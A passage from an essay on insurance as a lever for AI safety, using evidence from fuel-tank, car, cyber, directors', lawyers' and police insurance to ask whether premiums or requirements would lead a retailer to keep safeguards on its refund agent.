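Private insurers' prices varied widely with a tank's type and age. In 2004 one large insurer's basic price ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Replacing three 25-year-old single-walled tanks a year early could save an owner about $3,300 in premiums, at a cost of roughly $2,700, mostly in interest. An owner insured by the state fund had the same cost but saved nothing on premiums.

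Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks. Yearly leaks per 100 sites fell from 6.51 before the change to 2.56 after it in Michigan, from 5.23 to 2.82 in Illinois, and from 3.62 to 1.84 in Indiana. Leaks fell in all three states because new federal standards were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks, but Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more than Illinois's. Yin and colleagues calculate that the change prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

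About half of the extra improvement came from sites that stayed open throughout. In Michigan, these sites reduced their number of tanks, and the number of tanks over 20 years old per site stayed level while it rose in the other two states. The other half came from sites that closed. The share of sites that closed was no larger in Michigan than in Illinois, but those that closed in Michigan had leaked more. An insurer's prices can therefore reduce harm by driving out the worst operators as well as by improving the rest. The AI equivalent would be a deployer giving up its refund agent because nobody would insure it cheaply.

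The size of the effect depends on the method of comparison. Michigan started with more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have ended at about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. The extra improvement would then be 0.94, or roughly 2,000 leaks in eight years, instead of 1.53. That is still a large effect, but well below the published figure.

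Only one state switched, so anything else that happened in Michigan after 1995 could also have contributed. Yin and colleagues wanted the study repeated in the nine states that later closed their funds. They also considered whether privately insured owners might have hidden leaks to avoid higher premiums, but they think this is unlikely because state inspectors visited often, the federal fine for failing to report a leak was $11,000 a day, and anyone buying a site would normally test the soil. AI deployers face much less risk of being found out, because a leaked address leaves no physical evidence.

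The state funds had conditions too. Owners were supposed to meet the federal technical standards to qualify for payment, but officials seldom enforced this. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told the researchers that owners and legislators tended to "think of payment for cleanups as an entitlement". Refusing to pay would also have left the petrol in the soil. In the earlier model, *q*, the chance that a breach leads to a refused claim, was close to zero.

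Michigan therefore replaced a condition that officials rarely enforced with a price that owners paid every year. This is probably the most useful result for AI, because a developer or insurer may also hesitate to refuse a claim when the victims would go unpaid. However, private insurers didn't rely on price alone. Some refused to insure the oldest tanks. Insurers also made owners pay the first $5,000 or $10,000 of each loss, raised premiums after a leak, and could cancel the policy of an owner who had hidden one. The study can't show how much each of these measures contributed.

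It also can't show whether insurance improved daily upkeep, such as pressure tests and checks on rust protection, because nobody had collected maintenance records from before and after the change. The better double-walled tanks came with a 30-year manufacturer's warranty against corrosion, but owners got that protection by buying the tank. For the same reason, the leak figures don't show whether a warranty's terms ever led an owner to look after a tank more carefully.

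Many of these owners were close to judgment-proof, which should have made insurance less effective. Federal law partly solved this problem by requiring them to buy cover. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue that insurance could work where fines and rules do not. Small firms can escape a large fine by declaring bankruptcy, and firms ignore rules that require them to manage their risks well. But a premium is due before anything leaks, when the firm still has money.

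### Compulsory insurance for drivers

Forcing people to buy insurance can also make them less careful. Most American states made car insurance compulsory at different times between 1970 and 1997. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) used these laws to estimate what happens when uninsured drivers become insured.

The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by about 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9 percent. Cohen and Dehejia used only the part of the fall that the laws caused, so that other differences between states wouldn't distort the result. They estimate that each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers led to about 2 percent more road deaths. It is striking that a promise to pay other people's losses could have this effect, since careless drivers also risk their own lives.

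The estimate should be treated with caution. The two figures together imply that a typical law should have raised deaths by about 5 percent, but when Cohen and Dehejia compared deaths directly before and after the laws, they found no consistent change. Deaths fell slightly in one version of the comparison and rose slightly in another, and neither change was distinguishable from chance. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured, and were now breaking the law, drove more carefully to avoid attention. That is possible, but the main result still depends on assuming that the laws affected deaths almost entirely through the number of insured drivers.

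*On the Road Again*, a later study of American states from 1982 to 2006, found a similar pattern, with more road deaths where states had raised the minimum cover that drivers had to buy. This association may not be causal, because states that raised their minimums may have differed in other ways.

Michigan's tank owners also had to buy insurance, yet their leaks fell. A state fund already covered them at almost no cost, so moving to private insurance gave them more to lose, whereas the drivers in Cohen and Dehejia's study went from no cover to some and had less to lose. Without a monitoring device, an ordinary car insurer also can't see how someone is driving from week to week. It sets its price from facts such as the driver's age, address and past accidents, so a newly insured driver can speed up without paying more until something goes wrong.

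A law requiring AI deployers to carry insurance could have either effect, depending on whether premiums rose when a deployer turned off a safeguard. Trout's doubts about compulsory insurance for small deployers therefore seem reasonable.

### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

Cohen and Dehejia also estimate that "no-fault" laws, which limit people's right to sue after a car accident, raised road deaths by about 6 percent. Fear of a lawsuit seems to make some drivers more careful, even though insurance would pay most of the cost.

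The same fear of being sued may lead doctors to order extra care that doesn't make patients safer. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied the American military's health system, in which service members on active duty could not sue over negligent care at military hospitals, but their families could. They found suggestive evidence that hospitals spent about 5 percent less on inpatients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to those patients.

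The study concerns liability, and no insurer had set terms for the doctors, but it shows a risk for AI. A deployer that fears an uninsured claim may add whatever would look good in court, such as more warnings or an extra sign-off. If insurers or developers then make those steps a condition of cover, deployers will comply and customers may be no safer.

### Which AI safeguards resemble a fuel tank

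The schemes that clearly changed behaviour did so by changing what people paid before any loss occurred. In each, the insurer could check what the customer had done, based the price on it, and had good reason to believe the action prevented losses. For example, a tank's age and construction are on record, and engineers had long known which tanks leak. In a Californian study that Yin and colleagues cite, more than 75 percent of leaks came from tanks or pipes over 15 years old.

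A double-walled tank also stays that way after it is installed. The closest AI equivalent is a hard limit on what a system can access. The retailer could connect its agent to a service that returns only the current customer's order. A stranger's message might still get past the filter, but the agent would have no other customer's address to reveal. A tester can check this by asking for another customer's record, and an engineer would have to rebuild the connection to remove the limit. An insurer could inspect such a limit once a year and give a discount with some confidence that it would stay in place until the next inspection.

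The filter is more like careful driving, because it can stop at any time. The drivers' relapse suggests that a discount based on one inspection would do little to keep the filter running. The continuous reporting that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes would be like leaving the device in the car permanently.

Human approval of refunds is even harder to monitor, because a log can show that somebody clicked "approve" without showing that they read the request. The car insurer's device measured braking and speed, which are close to the behaviour that causes crashes, but a count of approvals is a much less direct measure of the attention needed to catch a wrong refund. If insurers gave discounts based on that count, the retailer's staff might click "approve" faster without reading requests more carefully.

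The discount also has to exceed the cost of the safeguard. Suppose the retailer's premium without its filter would be $150,000, just enough to cover the expected claims on a $5 million leak. A 25 percent discount, the most that the cyber insurers mentioned earlier give, would save the retailer $37,500. The filter costs slightly more than that, at $40,000 a year, so the retailer would not keep it on for the discount alone. If the insurer passed on the filter's full value, the discount would be $100,000.

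To offer a discount that large, an insurer would have to know that the filter cuts the chance of a claim from 3 percent to 1 percent. Tank insurers had decades of experience with rusting tanks. AI insurers have had very few claims, attackers change their methods, and developers replace the underlying model several times a year. An insurer that isn't sure how well a filter works will offer a smaller discount, and the retailer may then decide that the filter isn't worth keeping.

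## Claims and premium data from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI cover with conditions attached, because customers can switch off a protection at any time, as the retailer can with its filter. Cyber insurers have had to judge safeguards they could not see for more than twenty years. Their policies cover data breaches, ransomware attacks (in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money) and the lawsuits that follow.

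In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to make the cyber insurance market grow, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which controls worked, then require those controls or offer discounts for them. Schwarcz, a law professor, and Wolff, who studies cyber security policy, think insurers have done little to make their customers safer. Their argument is stronger on discounts than on requirements.

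### How multi-factor login became a requirement

Insurers at first showed little interest in multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) draws on 235 sets of documents that insurers filed with regulators in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. The application forms had a median of 26 questions. Most covered technical protections such as antivirus software and firewalls, but fewer mentioned two-factor login, and the forms changed little over the decade.

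Ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, according to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. The broker Marsh advised its clients to concentrate on 12 controls, including multi-factor login, tested backups and patching (installing updates that close security holes). A business that fell short on any of them was more likely to be refused cover. By 2023, insurers treated these controls as a minimum requirement, according to Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*.

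Insurers could insist on multi-factor login because cover had become scarce. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have little power to demand better security when they compete hard for customers. They think insurers could have spread multi-factor login much earlier, and lessened the ransomware surge, if reinsurers and regulators had pressed them to agree on minimum standards. Instead, insurers began requiring it after many of the losses it might have prevented.

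Insurers probably deserve some credit for the spread of multi-factor login, as Riedenstein (2025) suggests in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, but it is hard to say how much. Cyberattacks also frightened firms that had no insurance, and many employees started logging in from home during the pandemic. A convincing test would compare insured and uninsured firms of similar size before and after 2020. Marsh McLennan's adoption figures don't allow this comparison because they don't separate insured from uninsured organisations.

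How insurers enforced the requirement also matters for AI. They asked about multi-factor login before selling the policy, so a firm without it could find out at once that it would get no cover, and didn't have to estimate *q*, the chance in the earlier model that a breach leads to a refused claim. But the spread of multi-factor login doesn't show that firms kept it on after filling in the form.

### Whether the required controls reduce claims

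Marsh McLennan matched organisations' answers to its security questionnaire with a year of American claims, from November 2020 to November 2021. It also counted incidents that customers reported but that caused no insured loss. That year, 9.6 percent of organisations had an incident of either kind. For each security control, the analysts divided the incident rate among organisations without it by the rate among those with it, so a figure of 2 means organisations without the control had twice the incident rate.

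| Control | Organisations that had it | Incident rate without it ÷ rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings ("hardening") | 96% | 5.58 |
| Software that manages administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 |
| Advanced protection on individual devices | 82% | 2.23 |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within a week | 24% | 2.19 |
| Yearly phishing tests of staff | 89% | 1.76 |
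| Multi-factor login for remote access, administrators and critical data | – | 1.44 |

The figure for multi-factor login means about 31 percent fewer incidents, but only for organisations that required it for remote access, administrators and critical data. Measured separately, requiring it for remote access had a ratio of 1.25. The ratios for administrators and critical data were about 0.85, so organisations with those protections had slightly more incidents. Scott Stransky, who runs Marsh McLennan's cyber analytics centre, told Cybersecurity Dive that many companies use it on some systems "so that they can rightfully say they have MFA" (multi-factor authentication). Another possible reason for the weaker results is that firms with valuable data attract more attacks and are also more likely to protect that data.

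The result for hardening is too large to credit to hardening alone. Only 4 percent of organisations lacked it. If the overall incident rate applies to the organisations in this comparison, about 45 percent of those without hardening had an incident, compared with 8 percent of those with it. A firm without a control that nearly all others have is probably badly run in other ways. Marsh McLennan looked at each control in isolation, so its figures can't separate the effect of hardening from the effect of those firms' other failings.

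Later Marsh McLennan research has the same difficulty. According to ShapeFin, it found that each 25 percent increase in the share of computers with endpoint detection, software that watches for attacks on individual devices, was associated with a 10 percent lower chance of a breach. TechIntelPro reports that it also linked incident response planning to a 13 percent lower chance. A response plan is mainly useful after an attacker gets in, so the second result probably reflects the kind of firm that writes plans. Marsh McLennan's explanation is that planning encourages better habits.

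Meyer, Romero and colleagues at Microsoft report a much stronger effect for multi-factor login. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, they found that over 99.99 percent of the accounts that used it stayed secure during their investigation. This is compatible with Marsh McLennan's modest figure, because a company has many accounts and an attacker who can't steal a password may get in through an unpatched server. Similarly, an AI filter could stop nearly every malicious message it checks and still prevent only some of the retailer's claims.

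Several kinds of data support fast patching. When Marsh McLennan compared incidents with security ratings from the firm Bitsight, how quickly organisations fixed important flaws correlated most strongly with incidents. Woods and Seymour (2023) reviewed studies of security controls in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* and found that reducing the number of systems exposed to attack was consistently the most effective measure, with fast patching second. Yet fewer than a quarter of the organisations in Marsh McLennan's data aimed to patch high-severity flaws within a week. Patching takes staff time every week, as human approval of refunds does, while a hardening tool enforces its settings automatically.

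Nearly all these researchers have a commercial interest. Marsh McLennan sells insurance and security advice, Microsoft sells login systems, and Woods and Seymour are both affiliated with Coalition, a cyber insurer. Marsh McLennan's weak result for partial multi-factor login is more believable because the broker had already been recommending the control to clients.

### Why insured firms have different losses

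Careful firms may be more likely to buy insurance, which would make insured firms look safer. But a firm may also buy insurance because criminals recently attacked it, which would have the opposite effect.

Insurers also choose their customers. Suppose half the firms applying for cover have multi-factor login and a 6 percent yearly chance of an attack, while the other half lack it and have a 12 percent chance. If insurers accept only the first half, insured firms will suffer half as many attacks as uninsured ones, even though no firm has changed anything.

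This makes it hard to interpret a German survey that Trout and colleagues cite. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70 percent at insured businesses and by 250 percent across the economy. Comparing growth rather than levels removes any constant difference between the groups. But if insurers were tightening their requirements during those years, the weakest firms would have dropped out of the insured group, and that alone would have slowed the growth in its losses.

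Trout and colleagues also compare insurers by loss ratio, the share of premiums an insurer pays out in claims and legal costs. Among the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in American regulators' data, the quarter with the lowest ratios paid out 29 percent on average. The gap between these insurers and the quarter with the highest ratios widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware surged. Trout and colleagues argue that pricing alone can't explain such differences, and that the insurers with lower ratios also chose customers carefully, required controls and gave useful advice.

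Some of that is probably true, but loss ratios are a poor measure of safety. An insurer that pays $30 million in claims has a ratio of 30 percent if it charged $100 million in premiums and 60 percent if it charged the same customers $50 million. Narrow policies and frequent refusals also lower the ratio. Each quarter contains only five groups, so a few very large claims could widen the gap in a bad year. When an insurer improves its ratio by turning away badly protected firms, criminals can still attack those firms.

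### What a control does to the premium

Early cyber insurers had little basis for their prices. In 56 of the filings that Romanosky and colleagues collected, the insurer explained to the regulator how it set prices. Some insurers relied on published surveys, some copied competitors, and others used figures from different kinds of insurance. One said it had received no claims in three years.

Of the 69 price schedules in the filings, 19 set a flat rate regardless of the customer's security. One of these flat rates was based on an assumed 0.2 percent yearly chance of a computer attack costing $49,800. That gives an expected loss of about $100, and the premium was $153. Another 11 schedules adjusted the price for standard factors such as industry and past claims. The remaining 39, more than half of the total, also used answers to security questions, at least on paper.

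Insurers sometimes lowered premiums for paperwork alone. A presentation also titled *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* reproduces one Californian insurer's rules. If a firm had a written security policy and reviewed it every year, the insurer multiplied its premium by between 0.80 and 0.90. If the firm did neither, the multiplier was between 1.10 and 1.20. On a premium of $5,000, a firm could save up to $2,000 this way without changing any computer settings.

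The discounts were also small in dollar terms. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) examined 26 pricing formulas from California and found a premium of $3,630 for an information company with $40 million in revenue. The largest security discount in the filings, 25 percent, would save that company about $900 a year. Even if its premium had tripled after the ransomware losses, the saving would be about $2,700, which would pay for very little staff time. By contrast, a firm that fails a minimum requirement may be unable to buy cover at all.

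FDD, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2019, just before the surge in claims, that insurers had not used premiums to encourage better security. In *Insurance vs Digital Harm*, Jain, Hrle and Woods studied 50 home and cyber policies for individuals in the United States and Britain and found no evidence of discounts for multi-factor login or antivirus software. Neither source shows what large companies pay today. Marsh McLennan says that security controls now affect prices for its clients, but gives no figures for the discounts.

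### Schwarcz and Wolff's argument about AI

Schwarcz and Wolff draw on this history to argue that insurance will do little to make AI safer, first because insurers lack data. Apart from breaches of personal information, companies did not have to report most cyber incidents, so insurers couldn't tell how often those incidents happened or what they cost. Attackers then changed tactics, and old claims became poor predictors of new ones. Most AI incidents also go unreported, and the technology changes even faster.

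*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) replies that every new risk lacks data at first, and that an AI system is much cheaper to test than a nuclear power plant. An insurer could send the retailer's filter 10,000 malicious messages and count how many got through. Trout and colleagues add that insurers could share such failure rates more freely than details of cyberattacks, because the rates reveal no personal information. These are good answers about the filter's performance, but a test can't show how many attackers will target the retailer or what tricks they will invent next year.

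Schwarcz and Wolff also object that questionnaires don't show how a company has set up its controls. A firm may encrypt its data badly, or forget to turn on multi-factor login for some old accounts, and still truthfully answer yes. Insurers keep using questionnaires partly because customers and brokers dislike anything more intrusive and might go to a competitor. Trout replies that cyber insurers have begun to scan customers' systems continuously and to get information from cloud companies.

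Scanning would suit some AI safeguards better than others. An insurer could message the retailer's agent at any time, as an ordinary shopper would, to test whether the filter blocks a known attack. It would learn little this way about whether a person approves refunds.

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that because insurers can't measure security well, most set premiums by revenue and industry, and customers learn that better protection won't save them money. This seems slightly overstated, since many insurers in the older filings did adjust premiums for security, but the discounts were small enough that the conclusion mostly holds. Trout answers that even a crude premium rises as a business does more, which discourages excessive risk. A premium based on the number of conversations might lead the retailer to use its agent less, but would give the retailer no reason to run a filter.

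Multi-factor login is a better answer, because insurers could refuse to sell a policy without it and didn't need to work out what it was worth to each customer. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that insurers require such controls, but doubt that insurers know which ones to choose. One reason is that insurers' lawyers sometimes hide findings about failed controls.

Marsh McLennan's data only partly support this doubt. Most insurers had stressed three controls: endpoint detection, management of administrator rights, and multi-factor login. The first two were associated with much lower incident rates and the third with a modest reduction. Hardening had the highest ratio but was not on the insurers' list. Trout takes insurers' agreement on multi-factor login and endpoint detection as proof that they can find protections that last. There is much less agreement about what works for AI. An insurer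 that required the wrong safeguard could make the retailer spend money on it instead of on a better one.

Schwarcz and Wolff's last concern is that a single failure could hit many customers at once. An attack on Windows or Amazon's cloud service could cause losses in every industry, so cyber insurers limit how much cover they sell and exclude some catastrophes. AI is similarly concentrated, with three companies supplying the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Trout argues that catastrophic risks give insurers their strongest reason to inspect customers, as they do at nuclear plants. This reason applies only once an insurer has agreed to cover the catastrophe, and Trout accepts that few want to do so for AI.

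Trout and colleagues also cite a finding that insurance covers only 28 percent of an insured business's losses in the average breach. With so little cover, the retailer in the earlier $5 million example would keep its filter on even if the policy didn't require it. Cyber insurance may therefore have had little effect on security partly because it covers too little to make firms careless.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should require companies to report AI incidents and test their systems, instead of waiting for insurers to act. They wrote mainly about the companies that develop AI, whose safety work is hard to reduce to a yes-or-no question. A deployer's filter is more like multi-factor login, because the developer often supplies it ready-made and an insurer can ask for it by name. An AI insurer could refuse to quote until a retailer switched on its filter. But the retailer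 could truthfully answer "yes" even if it ran the filter only for the agent on its website and not for the one that answers emails.

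## Interviews with insurers and the organisations they cover

Interviews can show things that claims data can't, such as what an underwriter does when a customer gives a worrying answer, or why a business ignores a security tool that comes free with its policy. They have produced conflicting answers. For example, police insurers seem to influence how forces train their officers, while the insurers of company directors take little interest in how those directors run their companies.

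### Security tools that clients leave unused

Shauhin Talesh, a professor of law and sociology, studied the American cyber insurance business between 2016 and 2022. His book *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (Talesh, 2025) draws on 70 interviews and visits to eight industry conferences. The interviewees included underwriters, brokers, lawyers, forensic investigators and risk managers, who buy insurance for their companies. *The Technologization of Insurance* (Talesh and Cunningham, 2021) reports on 60 interviews from the same project, so the two works aren't independent evidence.

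In 2018 Talesh called cyber insurers "compliance managers" for the businesses they cover. The description fits best after a break-in, when the customer phones a "breach coach", an insurer-vetted lawyer who advises on which state laws apply and often runs the response. The insurer also provides investigators, publicists and credit monitoring for the victims. Customers regularly use and value these services.

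Customers mostly ignore the services meant to prevent a break-in, such as staff training, scans for weak spots and a few hours of expert advice. Several interviewees had the impression that fewer than 10 percent of customers used them. Some customers feared that the insurer would use what it learned against them when they made a claim. Others were busy or doubted the quality of the services. One security expert pointed out that a $20,000 premium can't pay for $120,000 of security work. An underwriter suspected that customers saw the services as a bonus because they already had "that safety net in place with the insurance", which would be moral hazard.

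The fear of giving an insurer evidence would matter for AI too. If the retailer let its insurer monitor its filter in return for a discount, the insurer could later use the monitoring records to reject a claim.

Insurers could have made the tools a condition of cover, but they worried that customers would leave for a less demanding competitor. A wholesale broker told Talesh and Cunningham that whenever another company entered the market, "you scratch off another question" from the application form. Insurers also rarely checked small firms' answers until there was a claim.

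One company's head of information security described an insurance form with about forty questions. The previous year, a colleague had answered that the company had a written security plan, an incident response plan and yearly risk assessments, without knowing whether this was true. The security chief changed these answers to no, so that a false statement wouldn't endanger a later claim, and warned the finance chief that the premium might rise. The insurer renewed the policy at a lower premium and never asked about the changes. Fear of losing cover led the company to correct its form, but not to do the work of writing and following a security plan.

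Many insurers also paid outside firms to scan applicants' systems over the internet, often without telling the applicants. Because the scans could be misleading and caused friction with buyers, some insurers didn't share the results with applicants, who then couldn't use them to fix weaknesses.

Brokers used databases of past losses to sell bigger policies. In one chart that Talesh and Cunningham reproduce, two losses at similar companies, of $1.55 million and $18.6 million, had exceeded the customer's proposed limit of $1 million. The software reported an average excess of about $9.1 million, but without the larger loss the figure would have been about $0.55 million.

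Two newer insurers, Coalition and At-Bay, built security monitoring into their insurance. An interviewee said At-Bay reassessed every policyholder about once a month and contacted those that had become vulnerable. It had recently found almost two dozen with a flaw in their Citrix software that a ransomware campaign was exploiting. This is an insurer's account of its own work, but it is specific enough to check. Monthly scans solve the problem of customers being too busy to use a tool, but they may not reassure distrustful customers.

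Insurers have reason to exaggerate their influence. Most of the insurers and brokers whom Talesh interviewed believed that they changed customers' behaviour, and an interviewee told Cybersecurity Dive that cyber insurers "force" businesses to examine their backups and logins. Customers have a similar reason to exaggerate how careful they are, and the colleague who ticked yes on the form might have given a researcher the same answer. Admissions that reflect badly on the speaker are more credible. For instance, a former underwriter called the free services "a great marketing tool" and said that clients didn't use them.

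### When cyber cover became scarce

Talesh and Cunningham mostly describe a market in which cover was cheap and insurers wanted more customers. Mott, Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place*, studied the stricter market that followed the ransomware losses. They concluded that the stricter market did not help more businesses get insurance, and that insurance at best helps those that can get it. If AI insurers became equally strict, some deployers might go without insurance and leave their safeguards unchanged.

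Small businesses have the most to lose from this. In slides about the research, co-author Nurse (2023) quotes an interviewee who said smaller clients need insurers' services most because they have no large IT department to ask for advice. Yet Talesh and Cunningham found that insurers rarely held a proper conversation with businesses earning under $250 million a year, so the retailer would probably get a form and a scan instead.

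The professionals in the ransomware study, who handle such attacks, also disagreed about whether insured victims were more likely to pay a ransom. This is a factual question about moral hazard, so a count of payments by insured and uninsured victims would be better evidence than more interviews.

Another study, which Talesh summarises, suggests that the kind of loss an insurer covers also affects what it tries to prevent. Tom Baker and Anja Shortland interviewed 25 people familiar with kidnap, ransomware and cyber insurance. They concluded that European kidnap insurers concentrate on containing the crime, while American liability insurers concentrate on reducing legal liability. Insurers that cover AI liability could also concentrate on reducing legal liability.

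### Company directors

Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders or others sue the people who run a company. Baker and Griffith, in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2006), expected these insurers to watch their customers closely. Because shareholders can already spread their risk by owning shares in many companies, the insurance might help them most by supervising the directors.

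Baker and Griffith interviewed brokers, underwriters and others, and found that insurers barely supervised their customers. According to Insurance Journal, the insurers neither required customers to prevent losses nor helped them do so, and they let customers choose their own defence lawyers. *Failed Governance* (2018), an essay on Baker and Griffith's later book, adds that premiums didn't vary with risk.

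Baker and Griffith argue that this is partly because managers buy the policy for their own benefit. The company pays for it, it protects them personally, and they have little wish for an outsider to restrain them. Verstein (2022) argues in *Changing Guards* that an insurer that expects to keep a customer for years has less need to prevent a loss, because it can recover the money through later premiums. Verstein proposes making companies change insurers regularly.

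This explanation and the one from the cyber interviews, in which insurers demanded too little because customers could leave too easily, seem to conflict but can both be right. A retailer that can switch insurers every year gives its insurer more reason to prevent claims, because the retailer may leave after one, but less reason to ask questions that may also drive the retailer away. The cyber interviews suggest that the second incentive is stronger in a new market.

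Talesh thinks cyber insurance should work better than directors' insurance because no organisation benefits from a cyberattack, whereas directors sometimes benefit from taking risks. The retailer is in between, because it doesn't want its customers' addresses to leak but gains sales every day from a weaker filter.

### Lawyers

Nearly half of the firms in the AmLaw 100 and 200, two rankings of US law firms by revenue, belong to mutual insurers owned by their policyholders. Baker and Swedloff (2017), in *Mutually Assured Protection Among Large U.S. Law Firms*, investigated why, since commercial insurers would cover the same firms with far less supervision and fewer demands. Members of a mutual must contribute capital and partners' time, and must reveal their finances, strategic plans and how they manage risk, even though the other members are competitors.

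Temple Law School's *How Law Firms Purchase Malpractice Insurance*, which describes the same research, reports that many large firms wanted advice on avoiding claims, so insurers weren't forcing it on them. A low rate of claims among members of mutual insurers might therefore show only that careful firms join. But Baker and Swedloff find that mutuals also improve the behaviour of commercial insurers, which benefits firms that never joined.

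By contrast, *Regulators at the Margins* (Levin, 2016) found that malpractice insurers had only a marginal effect on the conduct of lawyers who work alone or in small firms. Title insurers, which cover faults in the ownership of property, had much more influence over some of them. This is probably because many property lawyers earn money by issuing title policies, so they would lose income as well as protection if the insurer dropped them.

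Levin suggested that malpractice insurers could do more. In reply, MyShingle's *As If Solos & Smalls Weren't Regulated Enough* (2016) argued that audits would cost insurers more than they saved on small policies. It also predicted that many solo lawyers would drop their cover if keeping it became too much trouble. This is one lawyer's opinion, but it fits what cyber insurers said about their own small customers.

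The idea that insurers regulate lawyers is older. Davis (1996), in *Professional Liability Insurers as Regulators of Law Practice*, gave the example of insurers that try to discourage lawyers from sharing offices. Charles Silver, another legal scholar, responded in *Professional Liability Insurance as Insurance and as Lawyer Regulation* (1996). One difficulty with Davis's view is that an insurer's reason for an exclusion can differ from the exclusion's effect. A life insurer that excludes deaths from rock climbing doesn't necessarily want its customers to climb less. It might even prefer them to climb more, because it doesn't have to pay if they die climbing. Likewise, an insurer that excludes all AI claims has no financial reason to care whether the retailer's filter is on.

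### Police forces

American towns and counties buy insurance against lawsuits over their police. The policies often cover even assault and discrimination. In *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016), a summary of his own research, the legal scholar John Rappaport acknowledges that this creates an obvious moral hazard. According to Jotwell, he interviewed more than thirty people, including insurance representatives, civil rights lawyers, municipal attorneys, police chiefs and consultants.

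Rappaport found insurers closely involved in police work. In an interview quoted by Overlawyered (2016), he recalled that one of his first discoveries was a pamphlet from the insurer Travelers on how to carry out a strip search. Some insurers train officers and review incidents in which they used force. Insurers also press police departments to change their written policies, and sometimes threaten to withdraw cover. Joanna Schwartz, who studies lawsuits against the police, noted that private insurers are relatively free of the political pressures that can block reform.

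These interviews are better evidence of what insurers do than of whether officers then hurt fewer people. Police chiefs may also blame an insurer for an unpopular change that they wanted anyway. But Rappaport also spoke to lawyers who sue the police, so he is less likely to have heard only the industry's version.

*An Insurance-Based Typology of Police Misconduct* (Rappaport, 2016) distinguishes areas where insurers seem to regulate misconduct well from areas where moral hazard probably outweighs their influence. For wrongful convictions, Rappaport suggested that insurers charge more when a force doesn't record witness interrogations on video, according to Carrier Management (2016). Recording is a specific safeguard that an insurer can ask for, and a missing video is easy to notice.

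### Why insurers intervene in some fields and not others

The researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by "regulate". Davis and Rappaport describe insurers that try to influence their customers, while Talesh asks whether customers became more secure. Cyber insurers would count as regulators in the first sense, since they offer plenty of advice. But insurers also behaved very differently across fields, and the interviews suggest several reasons that are relevant to AI.

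Competition weakens insurers' demands. Cyber insurers asked for little when they were competing for customers and for more when cover was scarce, although ransomware losses also gave them a new reason to ask. Specialist AI cover is scarce today, which is probably why AIUC can insist on a certificate. However, a retailer that relies on silent cover can avoid the specialists' questions. If large insurers begin to compete for AI customers, they may drop questions too.

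The force of an insurer's threats also depends on whether the customer can do without insurance. Losing police cover is serious for a small town, because a single judgment could ruin it, but a solo lawyer can often practise without malpractice insurance. The retailer is more like the lawyer, because it can run its refund agent uninsured. A company that sells AI agents to large businesses has less choice, because its customers may demand a certificate or proof of insurance. Insurers are therefore likely to influence AI vendors before they influence the businesses that use their products.

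Insurers also need losses to learn from. Police insurers see many lawsuits, and they can also learn from reviewing uses of force when nobody sues. Wrongful convictions are harder to learn from because a claim may arrive decades after the interrogation. AI insurers have seen hardly any claims so far. Like police insurers, they could review incidents that cost nothing, such as a wrong refund that staff caught in time, but the retailer would have to report its mistakes to an insurer that might later refuse its claim.

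It also helps if the insurer employs people who know the customer's work. Law firm mutuals can draw on partners from their member firms. Most cyber insurers relied on security companies for expertise, and many brokers couldn't explain which tools would help a particular client. In AI insurance, AIUC and Munich Re test systems before insuring them, but most insurers know little about how their customers use AI. Even a skilled tester who knows how models fail may not know the customer's work, such as how a refund desk operates in December.

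None of this helps much if the person who controls the safeguard doesn't want it. Partners in large law firms wanted advice, but directors apparently didn't want supervision. Sharing the insurer's goal isn't enough either, since cyber insurance customers wanted to avoid attacks but still left free tools unused. At the retailer, the finance director might welcome an insurer's advice that the sales department ignores.

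The recent surveys of the Lloyd's market and of corporate insurance buyers don't show whether a policy has stopped anyone from switching off an AI safeguard. To find out, a researcher would have to interview the engineer who controls the safeguard separately from the person who signed the policy, and compare both answers with the system's logs.

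## Refused claims, court rulings and statutes

The cyber insurers whom Talesh and Cunningham studied rarely checked a small firm's answers until it made a claim. In three public disputes, an insurer did check, then refused to pay or tried to recover what it had paid because a safeguard was missing. None of the three led to a reported ruling on whether the insurer was right.

### A manufacturer with partial multi-factor login

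International Control Services (ICS) is an electronics manufacturer in Illinois with 150 employees, according to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*. In March 2022 it applied to the insurer Travelers for cyber cover. Its chief executive and the person responsible for its network security signed a statement that administrators used multi-factor login. The policy began on 4 April. Its limit was $1 million, according to Reed Smith (2022).

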